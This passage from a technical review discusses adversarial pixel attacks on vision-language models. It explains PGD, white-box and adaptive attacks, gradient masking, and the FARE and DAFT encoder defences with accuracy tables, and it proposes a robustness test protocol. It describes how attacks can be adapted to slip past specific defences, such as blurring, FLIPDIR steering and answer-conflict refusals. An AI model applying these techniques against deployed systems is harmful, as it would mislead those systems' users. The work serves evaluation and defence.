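Qwen probably flips less often than that on robot scenes. In 79% of its searches on those scenes, VISFLIP found no suitable pair, nearly always because 15 variants in a row left the answer unchanged. If so, FLIPDIR would disturb a larger number of stable answers than the number of flipped answers it recovered. FLIPDIR also changes some answers on unaltered images, which the break-even figure does not include.

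### Bounded pixel attacks

VISFLIP keeps whichever random variant changes the answer, so it resembles a weak attack with at most 50 guesses. A bounded pixel attack uses a directed search instead of random guesses. It can change every colour value in the image, but each by at most ε. At ε = 4/255, a value of 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124.

The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes pixels much as VILLA changes embeddings. At each step, it moves every colour value in the direction that raises the model's loss, then pulls back any value that has passed the limit. With a limit of four and steps of one, a value of 120 could rise to 124 in four steps, and PGD would undo a fifth step to 125.

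A simplified calculation shows why such small changes can matter. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values. Suppose that moving any one of them by one step changes the model's score for "yes" by 0.001, up or down, and that these effects add together. If each value moves four steps in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.7. If an attacker chooses the right direction for every value, the score shifts by 120. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise and fail completely against an attack of the same size.

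#### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacer has the model's weights and can calculate these directions exactly. A black-box attacker works only from the model's outputs, or attacks a similar open model and hopes the altered image also works on the target. Either attacker may try to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a specific answer (a targeted attack).

Tests of a defence must also include attacks adapted to it. Suppose a system slightly blurs every image before the model sees it. An attack designed for the unprotected model may fail because the blur removes the pattern the attacker added. But an attacker who knows about the blur can include it when computing the attack, and so search for a pattern that survives.

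Such an adaptation can be specific to one method. FLIPDIR, for example, steers only when two tokens are nearly tied in the model's prediction. An attacker who knew this could search for an image that makes the model confident in a wrong answer, and steering might never start. This is not a flaw in the work, because the researchers designed FLIPDIR for changes made without an opponent, but success on VISFLIP does not show whether the method would withstand such an attacker.

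Some defences also hide the slope that PGD follows without removing the weakness. If a system rounds its inputs coarsely, a tiny change often has no effect, so the calculated slope is zero and PGD stays where it is. The model may look robust even though a larger step within the limit would still fool it. Other searches, such as trying changes directly, can reveal the weakness.

### Consistency between clean and attacked images

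Training a VLM's image encoder to resist attacks can protect the whole model without changing its language model. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on FARE, a method from the 2024 paper *Robust CLIP*.

FARE is a consistency loss between clean and attacked images. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, F₀, and trains another copy, F. For each clean image x, an attacker searches for the altered image xₐ that makes the two encoders disagree most, and training then reduces the disagreement:

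minimise over F the average over x of [ max over xₐ within ε of x of ‖F₀(x) − F(xₐ)‖² ]

If the frozen encoder represents the clean image as (0.6, 0.8) and the encoder being trained represents the attacked image as (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Training moves the second pair of numbers closer to the first.

This loss needs no labels, and the frozen target prevents the collapse that occurred when MedGemma was trained on agreement alone. If the encoder gave every image the same representation, that representation would be far from most of the targets. But the trained encoder also learns the original encoder's mistakes. If the original confuses two kinds of bird in clean photographs, the trained encoder learns to confuse them in attacked photographs as well.

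#### What captions add

Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning (DAFT) combines the FARE loss with a loss on captions. The second loss compares the attacked image with its own caption and with the most similar caption from another image in the batch. With s as the cosine similarity, it is

max(0, s(attacked image, wrong caption) − s(attacked image, right caption) + 0.2)

If the similarities are 0.25 for the wrong caption and 0.30 for the right one, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once the right caption leads by at least 0.2. DAFT gives the FARE loss half the weight of this loss, and during training the attacker tries to raise the combined loss.

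Wang and colleagues trained CLIP's encoder on captioned COCO photographs, using ten PGD steps with a perturbation limit of 4/255. They then put the encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and attacked the full model at three limits. Each attack ran for 100 steps at low numerical precision, then for 100 more at higher precision on the questions the model still got right.

The table shows average accuracy on four VQA datasets. TeCoA is an older defence that trains on class labels such as "dog" or "car".

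| Encoder | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 55.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 43.0% | 26.1% | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| FARE | 48.1% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 15.2% |
| DAFT | 47.5% | 30.1% | 24.5% | 16.6% |

An attack that changes each colour value by at most two steps removes almost all of the undefended model's accuracy. With DAFT, the model keeps a substantial part of its accuracy, but even this small attack lowers its score by 17 points compared with clean images.

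DAFT also lowers accuracy on clean images by nearly eight points. The largest drop, from 45.3% to 25.2%, was on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in a picture. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 42.4%. In a separate test in which CLIP classified satellite images, accuracy on clean images fell from 63.1% to 16.3%.

Most of the protection comes from the consistency loss between clean and attacked images. At 2/255, that loss alone gave 29.0% on the VQA tests, the caption loss alone gave 24.2%, and the two together gave 30.1%. DAFT's lead over FARE is about one point at each limit. With 1,000 questions from each dataset, the margin of error on a single average is about 1.4 points, so the lead could be partly due to chance.

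#### How strong the attacks were

Any image within 2/255 of the original is also within 4/255, so a perfect attack cannot leave a model more accurate at the larger limit. In the satellite test, however, FARE's accuracy rose from 3.7% at 2/255 to 6.8% at 4/255. Either the two tests used different images or the attack at 4/255 missed changes that the attack at 2/255 found.

According to one caption in the paper, the example images were made by attacking the original LLaVA and then shown to models with the new encoders. That would test only whether attacks made for the original model also work on the others. The large drops in the main results suggest that Wang and colleagues attacked each defended model directly in those experiments, which is a harder test.

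Their defence covers only the image encoder. They leave attacks on the text, and VLMs that don't use CLIP, to future work.

### Why agreement between questions does not stop an image attack

A question-pair loss and an adversarial loss hold different things fixed. With f as the model, x as the image, g as the answer map and D as a measure of disagreement, they are

question pair: D(g(f(x, q₁)), f(x, q₂))

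attacked image: D(f(x, q), f(xₐ, q))

The first loss compares two answers based on the same image. It never compares the answer for a clean image with the answer for an attacked one, so it can be zero no matter how much an attack changes the answer.

The photograph of a batter hitting a baseball shows what this allows. A consistent model answers "yes, he has hit it" and "away". An attacker alters the pixels so that the model sees a pitch on its way to the batter, and it now answers "no" and "towards". Both answers have changed and both are wrong, but they still fit the answer map. An invented test of 100 pairs could look like this:

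| | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 80 | 5 |
| Only one correct | 10 | 10 |
| Both wrong, in agreement | 10 | 85 |
| Consistency | 90% | 90% |
| Joint correctness | 80% | 5% |

The bound that Liu and colleagues proved doesn't help here, because it puts no ceiling on the errors of a highly consistent model.

Linked questions could still make an attack slightly harder if the system asks both and refuses to answer when the answers conflict, since an attack that changes only one answer will then trigger a refusal. An attacker who knows about this check can add the losses for both questions and search for an image that changes both answers. This might even be easier against a consistent model, because the model may derive both answers from one internal representation of the scene, and changing that representation would change both. No experiment has settled whether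 this happens, but *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single altered image can sway a VLM's answers to many different questions.

Training on pairs of images comes closer to the second loss. ConsistRoll compares answers across rotated copies of an image, and SAGE includes image flips among its rules. Both use a short list of changes, but an attacker can choose from a very large number of pixel patterns. Even a loss that compares clean and attacked images can fail, as adversarial logit pairing did.

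#### Whether anyone has tested it

No published work appears to test ConVLM, SAGE or PIRL under bounded pixel attacks. Jing and colleagues studied only agreement between questions about the same image, and tested ConVLM on ConVBench, V\*Bench and InfoVQA, none of which contains attacked images. Liu and colleagues tested SAGE on video and spatial benchmarks. Tang and colleagues trained PIRL against an adversary, but the adversary's main search changes instruction embeddings instead of pixels.

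In these three papers, "robust" therefore means something other than resistance to pixel attacks, such as answering both questions correctly or coping with a new template. A more recent question-pair method may have been tested against pixel attacks. These three methods were not, and the form of their losses gives little reason to expect that they would protect against such attacks.

### A minimum test for adversarial robustness

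A claim that consistency training protects a VLM against image attacks would need at least these tests:

1. Train three versions of the same model: one left unchanged, one trained on the linked questions with correct labels alone, and one that also has the agreement loss or reward. Only the difference between the last two shows what agreement adds.
2. Report accuracy and joint correctness on clean images, because a defence can buy robustness by making the model worse at ordinary questions.
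3. Add random noise of the same size as the attack, to separate general steadiness from resistance to a search.
4. Attack each trained version directly, with full access to its weights, at limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Use several random starting points and more than one kind of search, and count a question as failed if any attempt succeeds.
5. Attack both questions in a pair at once, including a search for two wrong answers that fit the answer map. Report all four outcomes.
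6. Create an attacked image using one question and test it with others, including questions from outside the pair.
7. Include every part of the defence in the attack, such as a vote between answers, a refusal when they conflict or a steering step.
8. Check the attack itself. Accuracy should not rise as the limit grows, and it should approach zero when the limit is very large. A direct attack should also do at least as much damage as one borrowed from another model.
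9. Compare the result with an encoder trained by FARE or DAFT, since these methods target pixel attacks and need no linked questions.

The agreement term would count as improving robustness if it raised joint correctness under the strongest attack without an equal loss on clean images. Higher consistency on attacked images would not be enough, because the attacker in the fifth test tries to increase consistency.
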